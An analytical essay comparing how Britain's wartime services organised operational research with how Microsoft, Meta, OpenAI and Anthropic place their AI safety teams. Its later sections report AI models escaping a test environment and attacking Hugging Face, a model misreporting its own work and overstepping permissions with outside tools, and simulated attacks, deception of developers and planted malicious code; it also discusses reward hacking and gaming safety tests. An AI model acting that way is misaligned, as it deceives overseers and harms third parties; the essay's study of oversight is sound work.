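Neither the Army nor the Navy organised its analysts as Blackett recommended, although he worked for both. The Army put its analysts in a research establishment of the Ministry of Supply, which developed and supplied the Army's weapons. The Navy kept its analysts together at the Admiralty. In 1943 MAP argued that it should control the RAF's scientists too. By then the RAF's separate sections had shown some weaknesses, particularly in sharing out scarce scientists and spreading good ideas between commands.

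### The Army's analysts under the Ministry of Supply

General Sir Frederick Pile, who ran the Army's Anti-Aircraft Command, appointed Blackett in September 1940 to help its gun crews hit bombers they could not see. Blackett's team of physiologists, physicists, mathematicians and surveyors had no specialist knowledge of radio. They spent much of their time at gun sites during the night raids on London.

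In one of their first investigations, the scientists went to gun sites and compared the aiming errors of well-adjusted radar sets with the slope and surface of the ground and the position of nearby metal huts. They found that these surroundings could make a set that had worked well in a laboratory give the gunners false readings. The interference was so strong that the Army had to lay mats of wire netting around the receivers to give them a level, evenly conducting surface.

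In May 1941, two months after Blackett left for Coastal Command, his group became the Operational Research Group of the Air Defence Research and Development Establishment. This put it under the Ministry of Supply, and Basil Schonland, a South African physicist, soon took charge. *Operation Research and 21 Army Group* (Copp, 1994) argues that this position left the analysts with very little direct connection to the Army. They had begun to study military operations by May 1942, but according to the Air Ministry's RAF history they worked mainly on improving new weapons and equipment.

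An exchange in Parliament that August gives the same impression. Hansard (1942) records that a member asked the Minister of Supply which classes of equipment the operational research sections would cover, and the minister replied that they would eventually cover practically all of them. Neither man mentioned tactics, though a question to a supply minister would naturally be about equipment. Seven sections were at work in Britain and the Middle East. One of the minister's officials shared responsibility for them with the Scientific Adviser to the Army Council, the Army's governing body.

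The adviser, the physicist Sir Charles Darwin, had permission to suggest "from the scientific standpoint methods of waging war". But the directors of the Army's branches, who sat on the same council, opposed any interference in operational matters. Moving the analysts out of the ministry would not by itself have given them access to operations, because much of the Army did not want them there.

Schonland gained access to the Army through its training schools. Omond Solandt, a Canadian scientist at the tank school at Lulworth, was studying how tank design affected the crew's efficiency and fatigue, and his team joined Schonland's group in 1943. Another section went to the infantry school at Barnard Castle, where it analysed weapons and tactical problems in reports that Copp considers influential. So analysts who belonged to a weapons ministry could do useful work on tactics when officers welcomed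 them. At the schools they could test weapons and question experienced soldiers, but they could not collect evidence from actual battles.

In February 1943, after more than a year of joint control by the Ministry of Supply and the War Office, the group left the research establishment and became the Army Operational Research Group. It expanded into eight sections, covering subjects from gunnery to land mines. The ministry may have kept some formal responsibility for the analysts after its laboratory had stopped directing them. The National Archives' catalogue of the group's papers lists an Operational Research Group under the Ministry of Supply until 1948, and the War Office's group only from 1946, though catalogue dates are a rough guide.

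### From Cairo to Normandy

The Army sent a section to the Middle East in the summer of 1942 and attached it to General Headquarters in Cairo, which looked like the arrangement Blackett wanted. But when the scientists proposed to study how well anti-tank guns worked, they learned that they could do this only in the battle area, where no headquarters officer except the commander-in-chief could go.

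Blackett had wanted scientists near the operations room because the RAF's evidence arrived there, but much of an army's evidence stayed on the battlefield. The Air Ministry's history reprints detailed advice on how to interpret it, written by the section that later worked in north-west Europe. Bodies in a wrecked vehicle, for example, meant that the crew had not destroyed it themselves, and the state of the plants around it gave a good idea of when it had burned. An analyst confined to Cairo could not learn these things, no matter how senior the general he reported to.

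A section formed for Italy in June 1943 had no means of getting local commanders to take notice of its reports, although 12 of the 15 dealt with an important subject, the accuracy and effectiveness of artillery. One member wrote that a new type of unit made little headway without a powerful sponsor, which this one lacked. A Canadian officer in the section finally got the attention of Eighth Army's headquarters with a study of how fast the soils of the Po Valley dried out.

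Darwin's successor, Charles Ellis, tried to get better terms for the section that would go to France with 21 Army Group. Late in 1943 he asked its new commander, General Bernard Montgomery, whether he would like a small team of scientists to observe his battles. Montgomery is said to have replied, "I observe my own battles." But he accepted a scientific adviser on his staff, and Ellis chose Schonland.

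Schonland became a brigadier, in theory the equal of the officers who headed Montgomery's intelligence and operations staffs. Dickins, at Bomber Command, ranked two grades lower on the equivalent scale. Schonland also had ready access to Montgomery's chief of staff, Freddie de Guingand, and was promised anyone he wanted from the research group in England at short notice. But Montgomery would not allow a formal link with that group, because he did not want outsiders to have information about his operations.

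The section's first report from Normandy examined how the Army's self-propelled guns had performed on one sector of the D-Day beaches. The gunners had followed their doctrine, but their fire had done no serious damage to the German defences. Copp notes that the navy, the air force and the Royal Artillery did not want to hear this kind of result.

Another unwelcome finding followed in July. After Bomber Command attacked Caen in support of the Army, two members of the section, Michael Swann and H. A. Sargeaunt, went without being asked to see what the bombs had achieved. They wrote tactfully about the possible effect on German morale, but showed that the bombing had made little difference to the battle. Schonland took their report to de Guingand, and the section received orders to study every later heavy-bomber attack so that the Army would have its own assessment.

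The same organisation had supplied scientists to Cairo, Italy and Normandy, with very different results. Schonland's access to the chief of staff clearly helped in Normandy, since it turned an unrequested report into a regular task. But the section was also only half an hour's drive from the front, and Schonland and Solandt had picked some of its members for their knowledge of infantry, tanks and artillery. Second Army's neighbouring headquarters took no interest in operational research, so the scientists found their own subjects, such as how to locate German mortars and what was destroying British tanks.

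### The Navy's central group

When Blackett set up the Navy's department in 1942, he departed from his own rule by keeping it at the Admiralty in London. He occasionally sent observers to naval commands or units overseas, but unlike the RAF and the Army, the Navy had no permanent sections in the field. The department advised on strategy, tactics, gunnery, mining and radar, while the Navy's older scientific staffs continued to develop weapons.

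The Navy could do this partly because the Admiralty directed operations at sea itself, whereas the Air Ministry did not direct operations in the air. The Navy's analysts in London were therefore close to officers who could change an operation. The department also worked with Coastal Command's section, and the Air Ministry's history calls the relationship particularly fruitful, since Williams followed Blackett from the section to the department. For the war against U-boats, the Navy's central group could thus draw on the kind of section Blackett had recommended, one at an operational headquarters.

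Some naval questions also suited a central group better. In the section of its literature guide on the Admiralty's work, INFORMS highlights studies of convoy size. Suppose two convoys each have 40 ships and six escorts. If they combine into one convoy with the same spacing between ships, it covers twice the area of either, but its edge is only 41 per cent longer. Each of the twelve escorts then has about 30 per cent less edge to guard.

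Geometry alone can't show that large convoys are safer, because a U-boat that gets inside one has more targets. To find out whether they are, an analyst has to compare losses from many convoys over a long period. Convoy size also affects ports, merchant shipping and the distribution of escorts, which no single command controls. Copp associates the work on convoy size with Blackett's time at Coastal Command and says it was among the studies that reshaped Allied strategy.

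The US Navy combined a central group with analysts at operational bases. Its anti-submarine researchers started in Boston, and most moved to the fleet's headquarters in Washington in the summer of 1942. Some stayed in Boston because they could work most effectively there on anti-submarine methods for ships. ORG records that the group assigned members to nearly all the operational bases around the Atlantic.

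The American group was responsible for a subject instead of a command, so it also served the Army Air Forces, which cooperated with it at least as well as the Navy did. An analyst who belonged to one commander would have found it harder to work for two services. The naval groups are therefore evidence against a strict version of Blackett's rule, which would give every commander-in-chief his own section. They give weaker support to putting analysts under weapons developers, because both groups worked for organisations that were directing the war at sea.

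### MAP's claim on the RAF's scientists

By 1943 the RAF had operational research sections at its main commands but very little central organisation above them. The Operational Research Centre at the Air Ministry did little more than distribute reports and keep in touch with outside bodies. Meetings of the sections there became rare and stopped after February. MAP's Director of Scientific Research did more and more of the work of coordinating the sections with TRE and other scientific staffs.

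That summer Sir Henry Tizard pointed out to the Chief of the Air Staff that the Air Ministry was the only service ministry without a full-time scientific adviser. The Air Staff agreed it needed one. Sir George Thomson, professor of physics at Imperial College, took the post on 8 November. His job was to examine air operations and their weapons scientifically, and to speak for the Air Staff on scientific matters.

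MAP had until then been the RAF's accepted source of scientific advice, and its research director objected that Thomson's duties overlapped with his own. He argued that MAP should appoint and control all the scientists working for the Air Ministry, because it was responsible for the research, development and production of new equipment.

There were good arguments for this. The people who can redesign a radar set most need to know why it fails in service. MAP knew the scientists it had recruited and was well placed to judge their work. A single employer could also move a specialist from a quiet command to a busy one, which no commander-in-chief could do. Throughout the war R. S. Capon, one of the director's deputies, had been finding staff for the sections and linking them with the technical establishments, and the Air Ministry's history calls both services valuable. If the Air Ministry built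 up a rival body of scientists, the two groups might also give the Air Staff contradictory advice.

The Air Staff replied that operational research was separate from technical advice, and that the RAF had many operational and supply problems that MAP's scientists were not qualified to solve. The RAF's operational research sections were responsible to their commanders-in-chief, as Douglas had insisted at Fighter Command, and this did not fit MAP's system of control. The Air Staff denied that MAP had an exclusive right to advise it or any right to control part of the RAF's organisation. It conceded only that a MAP representative should join the Air Ministry to deal with the scientists, since MAP would go on supplying them during the war.

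MAP had never directed all the sections, so both sides' predictions about that arrangement went untested. But there was some evidence of how closely the sections already followed the producers. The Air Ministry's history says that the sections had a tendency to act as a "sales agency" for TRE's devices, but resisted it. They knew TRE's staff well and met them at its informal discussions, known as "Soviets". They also disagreed openly with TRE, which usually helped the development of the equipment.

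Coastal Command's section showed this independence when it studied why escort aircraft so often failed to meet their convoys. About 60 per cent of escort flights to the more distant convoys failed, and errors in the convoys' reported positions explained only about a third of these failures. The aircraft carried ASV radar, which should have helped.

The section compared the weather on successful and unsuccessful flights and found that average visibility was only about half as good on the unsuccessful ones. Poor visibility should have mattered much less if the radar had been finding many of the convoys, so the section concluded that the radar was giving crews little help. The command used this finding to support its request for radar beacons on the convoys' leading ships. But the section thought beacons would not be enough, and recommended guiding the aircraft in by ordinary wireless.

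In the method the command eventually adopted, the aircraft transmitted continuously while a ship took its bearing and sent back a short signal. This limited the risk of giving away the convoy's position. In an early check of 14 attempts, only five aircraft had met their convoy with the help of the signals, and another five had met it without them. The section found that most failures had mundane causes, such as too few staff or the wrong codes. The command improved its training and procedures, and in the last four months of 1943 fewer than 1 per cent of flights using the method failed.

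The RAF's section in the Middle East began its work on the same radar, ASV, largely by urging the command to use more of it. It had good reason to, because radar-equipped Wellington bombers flying from Malta had done well against shipping. Later it concentrated on analysing how the sets performed, including under German jamming. Reporting to a commander kept the scientists free of instructions from the laboratory that made the radar, but they were still judging equipment they had campaigned for.

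### Planned flying and the missing centre

The RAF's sections lacked central direction. The Air Ministry's history describes this with a comparison Tizard made in another context, of a body that was healthy enough but "has no head to control its overall rate of activity and growth". The effects were becoming noticeable by the middle of 1943, most clearly in a new way of organising aircraft maintenance.

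In 1942 Coastal Command was short of aircraft for hunting U-boats, and asked its section how to reduce maintenance and get more flying from those it had. Williams started the work and Cecil Gordon, a biologist, took it over. They found that keeping as many aircraft as possible ready to fly did not maximise a squadron's flying. An aircraft that stands ready all day flies no patrols, and if many stand ready, the mechanics soon run out of work.

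A squadron's technical work depended on the hours it flew, so one that flew 1,752 hours in a month would need about twice as much as one that flew 876. But the RAF was allotting mechanics by the number of aircraft in a squadron. The section proposed that a command should first decide how much it wanted to fly, then plan the maintenance and staff to match.

It tried this on No. 502 Squadron, which flew Whitley bombers on anti-submarine patrols. The squadron flew whenever the weather allowed, and added one flight per suitable day until one aircraft was always waiting for mechanics to become free, which meant the maintenance staff were fully occupied. One observer noted the state of every aircraft each half hour, while records of the men's work showed whether a shortage in one trade was holding up the others.

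In three of the trial's five months, the squadron flew 61 per cent more per aircraft than its own previous record and 79 per cent more than the best average any squadron had achieved over a single period. The section had made few changes to the maintenance organisation other than keeping it busy.

The section had set out its analysis in November 1942, but it was the beginning of 1944 before Gordon joined Thomson's staff to extend the system across the RAF. After the two men visited Flying Training Command that March, the command set up a section of ten scientists to introduce planned flying and maintenance. Transport Command formed a section in May, which also worked on maintenance. Fighter Command's scientists had meanwhile been investigating maintenance in their own way. In July 1943 their observers joined a night-fighter squadron and began recording every quarter of an hour what each mechanic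 was doing. Until Thomson arrived, nobody at the Air Ministry could compare such studies scientifically and recommend a method to the other commands.

A stronger centre would probably have spread planned flying sooner, but not to every unit in the same form. IBCC Digital Archive's *Officers advanced school*, a set of RAF teaching notes, explains that training units, unlike operational units, could forecast their flying accurately. It describes Coastal Command's patrols as a "variable opportunity" and fighters' work as a "fleeting opportunity". A fighter squadron may have to keep aircraft ready for a raid that never comes, which would be wasteful in a patrol squadron. A central adviser also might not have overcome some of the resistance. In Transport Command, technical officers greatly appreciated the section's reports, but senior officers tended to suspect the scientists of going beyond their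 advisory role.

The lack of a centre may also have contributed to a poor distribution of scientists. The RAF's Middle East section began work in February 1942 with three members. Its head, J. C. Bower, soon asked the Air Ministry for more, but he did not get enough until 1943, and in the meantime he recruited locally from the RAF and the Women's Auxiliary Air Force. The section reached its full strength of 25 in 1943, after the Battle of El Alamein in October and November 1942, and by May 1943 the campaign in North Africa was nearly over.

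The Air Ministry's history calls this a striking example of missed opportunities, because air operations had been so important in the period before the battle. The section's work on radio aids for aircraft supporting the Army also came late. By the time a squadron tried one of the methods in the desert, the enemy was in full retreat and officers had lost interest. At the end of 1942, Bomber Command's section alone had 36 members.

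Reporting to commanders-in-chief caused only part of the trouble. Scientists were scarce everywhere. After Larnder spent a useful fortnight in Malta in April 1942, the RAF's commander there asked for a scientist to stay permanently, but he could not have one. MAP was already recruiting the sections' staff, yet its influence over staffing had not produced the sensible distribution that should have been the main advantage of its director's plan.

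Thomson's appointment supplied part of what was missing. In January 1944 the Air Ministry replaced the Operational Research Centre with a small directorate. A few able scientists there carried out investigations for him, and other staff coordinated the sections. In June the Ministry added a branch for manpower and maintenance. But Thomson resigned that December, and the Air Staff did not appoint a successor until 1946. Until the war was ending, the Air Staff and MAP also put off the question of who should control the scientists.

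The two ministries settled the dispute in the summer of 1945, largely on the suggestion of Slessor, who by then was in charge of the RAF's personnel. The Air Ministry's scientific adviser would advise on the "user" aspects of equipment and operations, and MAP's scientific head on the "producer" aspects. The Air Ministry's adviser would also control all the research sections, both in the ministry and at the commands, so MAP lost its claim to the analysts and the commanders lost some of their control over them.

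User and producer questions were not always easy to separate. In July 1943 Fighter Command's section had organised a check of the equipment that identified friendly aircraft to radar stations. Sometimes the set in the aircraft was faulty, which was a matter for the producer. Just as often the crew had not switched it on or had failed to monitor it, and ground operators could miss a response that was on their screens. An investigator had to examine the whole chain to know whose problem it was. The settlement required the two advisers to keep in close touch over such cases. It lasted only until early 1946, when the Ministry of Supply absorbed MAP.

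The three services continued to run their operational research separately until the 1960s. Hansard's *operational research co ordination* records that the Defence Secretary, Peter Thorneycroft, decided in 1964 to centralise it under his Chief Scientific Adviser. He planned to concentrate most of the staff at the Army's operational research establishment at West Byfleet in Surrey.

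## AI safety teams under product and research executives: Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

The 1945 settlement could divide scientific advice between user and producer because each had its own ministry. An AI company is both user and producer, but its safety staff may still report to different executives. A research executive is responsible for training more capable models, while a product head is responsible for shipping and selling them.

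### Microsoft and Meta in 2023

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members at its peak in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. It helped product groups apply the company's responsible AI principles to their products. The team worked under John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president for AI. A reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of its members elsewhere in the company and left about seven. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off the rest, as part of 10,000 job cuts.

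The journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported that Montgomery had told the team that Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and said it had added responsible AI staff both there and in the product groups. Former members of the team objected that product staff often could not see how the office's principles applied to their work, which the team had been responsible for showing them.

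The team had also warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could threaten artists' livelihoods. The team suggested measures such as blocking requests that named living artists. Employees said Microsoft began releasing the tool without these measures, but Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response to the team's concerns.

Meta formed its responsible AI team in 2019 and moved it into its Social Impact organisation in 2022. In November 2023 the technology publication The Information reported that Meta had split up the team. Most members joined the group building generative AI products, whose head reported to the chief product officer, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said this would bring them closer to the development of its main products. An obvious objection was that people who had examined the company's AI from outside the product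 groups would now depend on one of those groups for assignments and promotion.

But even under the old arrangement, Meta's team had little autonomy, according to press accounts, and had to negotiate at length with other departments before it could put its ideas into practice. Neither this team nor Microsoft's seems to have had the authority to hold back a product, so each company mainly lost a group of specialists with time to look across many products.

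### Superalignment and its successors

OpenAI rearranged its safety work several times between 2023 and 2026. These were the main teams involved:

| Team | Its work | What happened to it | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI more intelligent than people | OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 | Other research teams |
| AGI readiness | Advising on preparations for very capable AI | OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024 | Other teams |
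| Mission alignment | Promoting the company's stated mission | OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 | Other teams |
| Safety systems | Testing models and building safeguards | OpenAI put it under a research vice-president in July 2026 | It stayed with the same team |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | The Financial Times reported its end in August 2026, and OpenAI denied it | Separate leads for each kind of risk |

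The Superalignment team began in July 2023 with strong backing. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its co-founders, led it with Jan Leike. According to Intelligibberish's *The Guard Dog and the Fortune Teller*, a critical blog post, the team was supposed to receive 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing power. Safety researchers need computing power to train and test models, and they compete for it with the company's other research and its products.

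Fortune (2024) reported the following May that OpenAI had not given the team the computing power it had promised. Sutskever and Leike left that month. Leike complained publicly that products had taken priority over safety, according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*. OpenAI then disbanded the team and spread its work among other research groups, saying this would integrate the work more deeply with the company's research.

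The team's work therefore stayed within research but lost its direct line to the chief scientist. That line had not been enough to secure the team's computing power. At Coastal Command, Joubert could not get his scientists the explosive they wanted because other departments controlled the supply, whereas OpenAI controlled its own computing power. Sutskever may also have lost influence before he left. In November 2023 he voted with other board members to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, and lost his board seat when Altman returned days later.

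Other safety researchers also left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) in August that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and that only about 16 remained. He thought those who left had given up individually. This was a former employee's estimate, but it suggests that merging the team into research had not persuaded many of its specialists to stay.

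When Altman created the mission alignment team in September 2024, he announced that its head, Joshua Achiam, would report directly to him. That direct line to the chief executive did not protect the team either, and it was disbanded after about 16 months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* records that its seven employees moved to other teams and that Achiam became the company's "chief futurist". OpenAI described this as a routine reorganisation, while Intelligibberish treated it as the loss of a second short-lived safety team.

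OpenAI also has a formal procedure, outside its reporting lines, for deciding how to handle dangerous models. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from across the company recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

That month the newsletter Obsolete reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had stepped down as head of preparedness. He had become an intern on a healthcare team. Obsolete also reported that OpenAI had put all governance of preparedness work under the advisory group. The preparedness staff could therefore work for one executive while their findings went to a committee, as long as their own managers did not soften them first.

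### Safety moves under research

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one executive. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced the change in a memo to staff, which Maxwell Zeff saw and reported on for Wired. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who had been vice-president of research and head of alignment (the work of making models behave as people intend) and became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, told staff that week that he was leaving.

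Heidecke's successor was Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams at the company. Chen named her interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. According to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter article, Glaese reports to Chen. A warning from one of Jain's staff would therefore normally pass through Jain, Glaese and Chen before reaching the chief executive.

It is less clear whom Heidecke reported to just before the merger. Intelligibberish's early 2026 headline, *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, implies that Altman had been responsible for safety until then. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted July's merger as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead. Both could be right if Altman had handed safety to a research executive earlier in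 the year. The July merger would then have added a layer of management, but not moved safety into research for the first time.

Chen's written explanation was that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told Zeff in a statement that safety staff needed to be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches.

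*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* drew the opposite conclusion from the same memo. It argued that OpenAI should have slowed down if models were arriving too quickly for the safety teams, and that the new structure moved safety further from the people who set the pace. This is only partly convincing. Chen and Glaese had more control over the pace of training than a separate head of safety would have had. But they were also responsible for keeping to that pace, and a head of safety who reported directly to Altman could have asked him to overrule them.

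Heidecke's departure is little evidence for or against the change, because many senior people left that summer, including the chief revenue officer and Altman's deputy. *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the company was clearing out weak leadership before it sold shares to the public. But the safety side lost a good deal of experience in a few weeks. Achiam left, and so did Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025.

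### Was the preparedness team disbanded?

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its subjects, with one person responsible for biological risks and another for cyberattacks. The company's reported reason was streamlining before the share sale.

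Constantin objected that no single team now had a complete view. The timing made this worse, because earlier in July OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI replied the next day that it had not disbanded the team. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". Constantin added the denial to the article and acknowledged that she should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

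In both accounts, separate people are in charge of separate risks, but the accounts differ over whether those people still form a team. OpenAI's reply weakens the complaint that nobody sees all the risks together, since Jain receives the work of all three leaders. However, she also runs the rest of safety systems. A dedicated head of preparedness would have had more time for dangers that span more than one of these risks, such as a model that is good at hacking and hides what it is doing. A cybersecurity specialist might measure the hacking and leave the concealment to somebody else.

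In the reply, OpenAI no longer called Jain interim and put the preparedness leads under her, but it announced no change in who she reported to. Going by Chen's July memo, when Jain explained OpenAI's decisions as safety chief that September, she reported to Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, who reported to Chen.

### Early influence on training

The best argument for this structure is that many safety problems begin in training, long before there is a finished model to test. In reinforcement learning, developers repeatedly give a model tasks and reward it for success. Suppose the reward depends on whether a program appears to work, and nothing checks whether the model has described its work honestly. The model may learn to claim that it ran tests it never ran. A safety researcher who sees the reward before training starts can ask for a check on honesty, rather than being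 left to recommend a patch, a delay or a cancellation a week before launch.

Safety researchers also need the training team's data. They may want earlier versions of the model, to find out when an unwanted behaviour appeared, or the records of what developers rewarded. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI until October 2026, studied why the reasoning that the company's Astra models write out as they work had become harder to monitor. Somebody outside the research organisation could have measured this change, but would have struggled to find its cause without the details of how OpenAI had trained the models.

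A shared manager can also prevent some arguments. If safety staff belong to a separate department and join a project late, they often have to ask to postpone a launch that sales staff have promised to customers. Glaese can put safety tests into the training schedule from the beginning and move researchers from improving a model to repairing it without negotiating with another department.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack depended on control over training. In its account of Astra's development, OpenAI wrote that it had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it strengthened its isolation and monitoring. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer, and restarted a big one on 28 August after setting new requirements. A department that could veto only releases could not have ordered these pauses, and the attack would have done Hugging Face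 much the same harm whether or not the models were on sale.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability as a second reason for caution. Under the company's framework, a model at that level needs safeguards during development, whether or not anyone plans to release it. Glaese helped present the new rules to reporters, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes her explaining that the requirements varied with the level of risk. At the same briefing, the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of the urgency of advancing the field.

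The pauses are only modest evidence for the merger, because they followed a serious attack on another company, after which almost any management would have had to act. They show that OpenAI's research leaders could stop their own training, but not that they would have done so in response to an internal warning.

### Grading one's own model

The main argument for keeping safety separate is that an executive who wants a model released should not also judge the warnings about it. Under the merged structure, Glaese's organisation trains models and decides how seriously to take their faults. She does not run the product side, which Greg Brockman, another co-founder, was leading by July. But a research organisation has also failed at a large part of its job if it produces a model late or produces one that nobody can sell.

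This need not involve hiding anything. Suppose OpenAI required a model to pass an honesty test, and a certain model had a one-in-five chance of passing on any attempt. If the staff run the test once, the model will probably fail. If its managers ask for a repeat after each failure and stop at the first pass, the model has a 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.8³) of passing within three attempts and a 67 per cent chance within five. Each repeat might have a respectable reason, such as a fault in the test or a small correction to the model, and everybody could report the final result truthfully.

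A manager can influence the result even earlier by choosing the questions. If she assigns most of the testers to biological weapons, the team will learn less about deception. She also decides promotions, so a researcher who has delayed two launches may hesitate to delay a third, even if nobody has criticised him. If researchers often hesitated like this, few written warnings would exist for anyone to find later.

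Separate testers would have biases of their own. People would blame them if a dangerous model got out, but nobody would thank them for a useful model that reached customers a month earlier, so they would have reason to ask for one more test. They would also know less about the model. At Fighter Command, the scientists who best understood the radar system's weaknesses were still formally employed by the laboratory that had developed it when they wrote their most important report.

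A company can reduce the bias and keep the benefits of a merger by fixing the pass mark and the number of attempts before testing begins, and by sending the results to several people at once. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes one such measure, an alignment test that a model must pass before the company's own staff can use it. This rule helps most when the executive who wants to use the model can't change the pass mark. The Safety Advisory Group could provide some of that protection, though the company's leadership makes the final decision.

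### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but researchers had raised concerns during internal testing (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, The Wall Street Journal).

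Jain told him that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more inclined to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model narrowly missed its safety standard.

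Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, pointed out that the decision had drawbacks for OpenAI, because it came the day before the company's annual developer event and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic, its main rival. He also responded to the suspicion that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to attract attention, noting that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

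This is good evidence against the strongest objection to a merged structure, that safety staff who answer to a research executive can never stop a release. Researchers inside the company raised concerns that led it to cancel a more capable model weeks before launch. Jain then gave the reasons publicly, under her own name.

But outsiders can't tell from one cancellation how often the structure works. Suppose one company stops every unsafe model and another stops one in ten. If each announces one cancellation, they look the same from outside, because the second company's nine other unsafe models look like ordinary launches. To tell the companies apart, an outsider would need to know how many serious warnings the safety staff had raised and what happened after each.

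The case also can't show that the reporting line was the cause. OpenAI was under unusual pressure that autumn, after its models had attacked other organisations over the summer. By October, 394 of its employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. A safety team reporting to the chief executive or the board might well have stopped the model that same month, and the leadership might have released it in a quieter year.

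The case was also easier than many will be. The testers had a clear comparison, because the model did worse than its predecessor on the same two points. OpenAI could drop this version and keep the underlying work, since it planned to build later models on the same base and expected them to be more capable. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A research executive might find it much harder to accept a warning about the base model itself, because months of training would be lost.

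The cancellation also counts slightly against the argument for early influence. Safety and research had shared a vice-president since July, yet OpenAI still found the problem, or at least acted on it, just before the launch. But eleven weeks was a short time for a new structure to affect how a model was trained, so later models will be a better test.

On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It invented identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into shared software. The institute noted that the model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but that it also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI's managers had approved Astra under the same structure that stopped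 its successor. The test results do not prove that the managers were wrong, since they may have weighed different tests and relied on safeguards around the model, but a structure that can stop one release may still allow another that outsiders find alarming.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's controls at each stage, including isolating models during research, testing their alignment before internal use, and monitoring them after release. OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. If the delays continue, they will be stronger evidence than the cancellation, because repeated delays are harder to attribute to one bad summer.

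### A resignation and three dismissals

David Robinson resigned soon after the Astra decision. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay published on 3 October, he argued that AI companies were not nearly careful enough and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blamed the company's culture rather than the lack of a particular rule. OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety practices. If Robinson was right about the culture, moving the safety teams to a different executive would have changed little by itself.

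That month OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They set out their side in a letter to the board's safety committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking information to the press and maintained that their contacts with outside safety organisations had been part of their jobs, while the company was still working out its rules. Wang had opened a sensitive message in an executive's email, which she could access for recruiting. She wrote that she did so by accident and reported it within minutes.

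In the letter, the three defend their own conduct, so it cannot settle whether OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss them. It does contain some evidence in favour of the merged structure, since they wrote that until the previous week they had been free to raise concerns and disagree openly. They worried that colleagues were now afraid to do either.

According to the letter, Balesni had discussed his outside work with board members and senior executives and had kept his own managers informed. His access to senior people had not made his position secure. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how its employees may work with outside safety organisations.

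## Safety decisions that go to the chief executive: Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At OpenAI, a warning from the safety staff normally passes through research executives before it reaches the chief executive. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the staff's assessment of catastrophic risk goes to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who decides with one other person what to do. This is close to the wartime arrangement in which a section answered to its commander. Google DeepMind uses review councils, and its chief executive's role is less clear.

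### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The policy puts a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of carrying it out. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over the post in 2024, according to the website AI Productivity. The previous officer, Sam McCandlish, was another co-founder and the chief technology officer. Both men held senior technical jobs at the company whose models they had to judge.

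Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models, which it prepares in four steps.

| Step | Who acts |
|---|---|
| Assess the risks and draft the report | Specialists on Anthropic's staff |
| Look for weaknesses in the draft | Other staff, and usually trusted outsiders |
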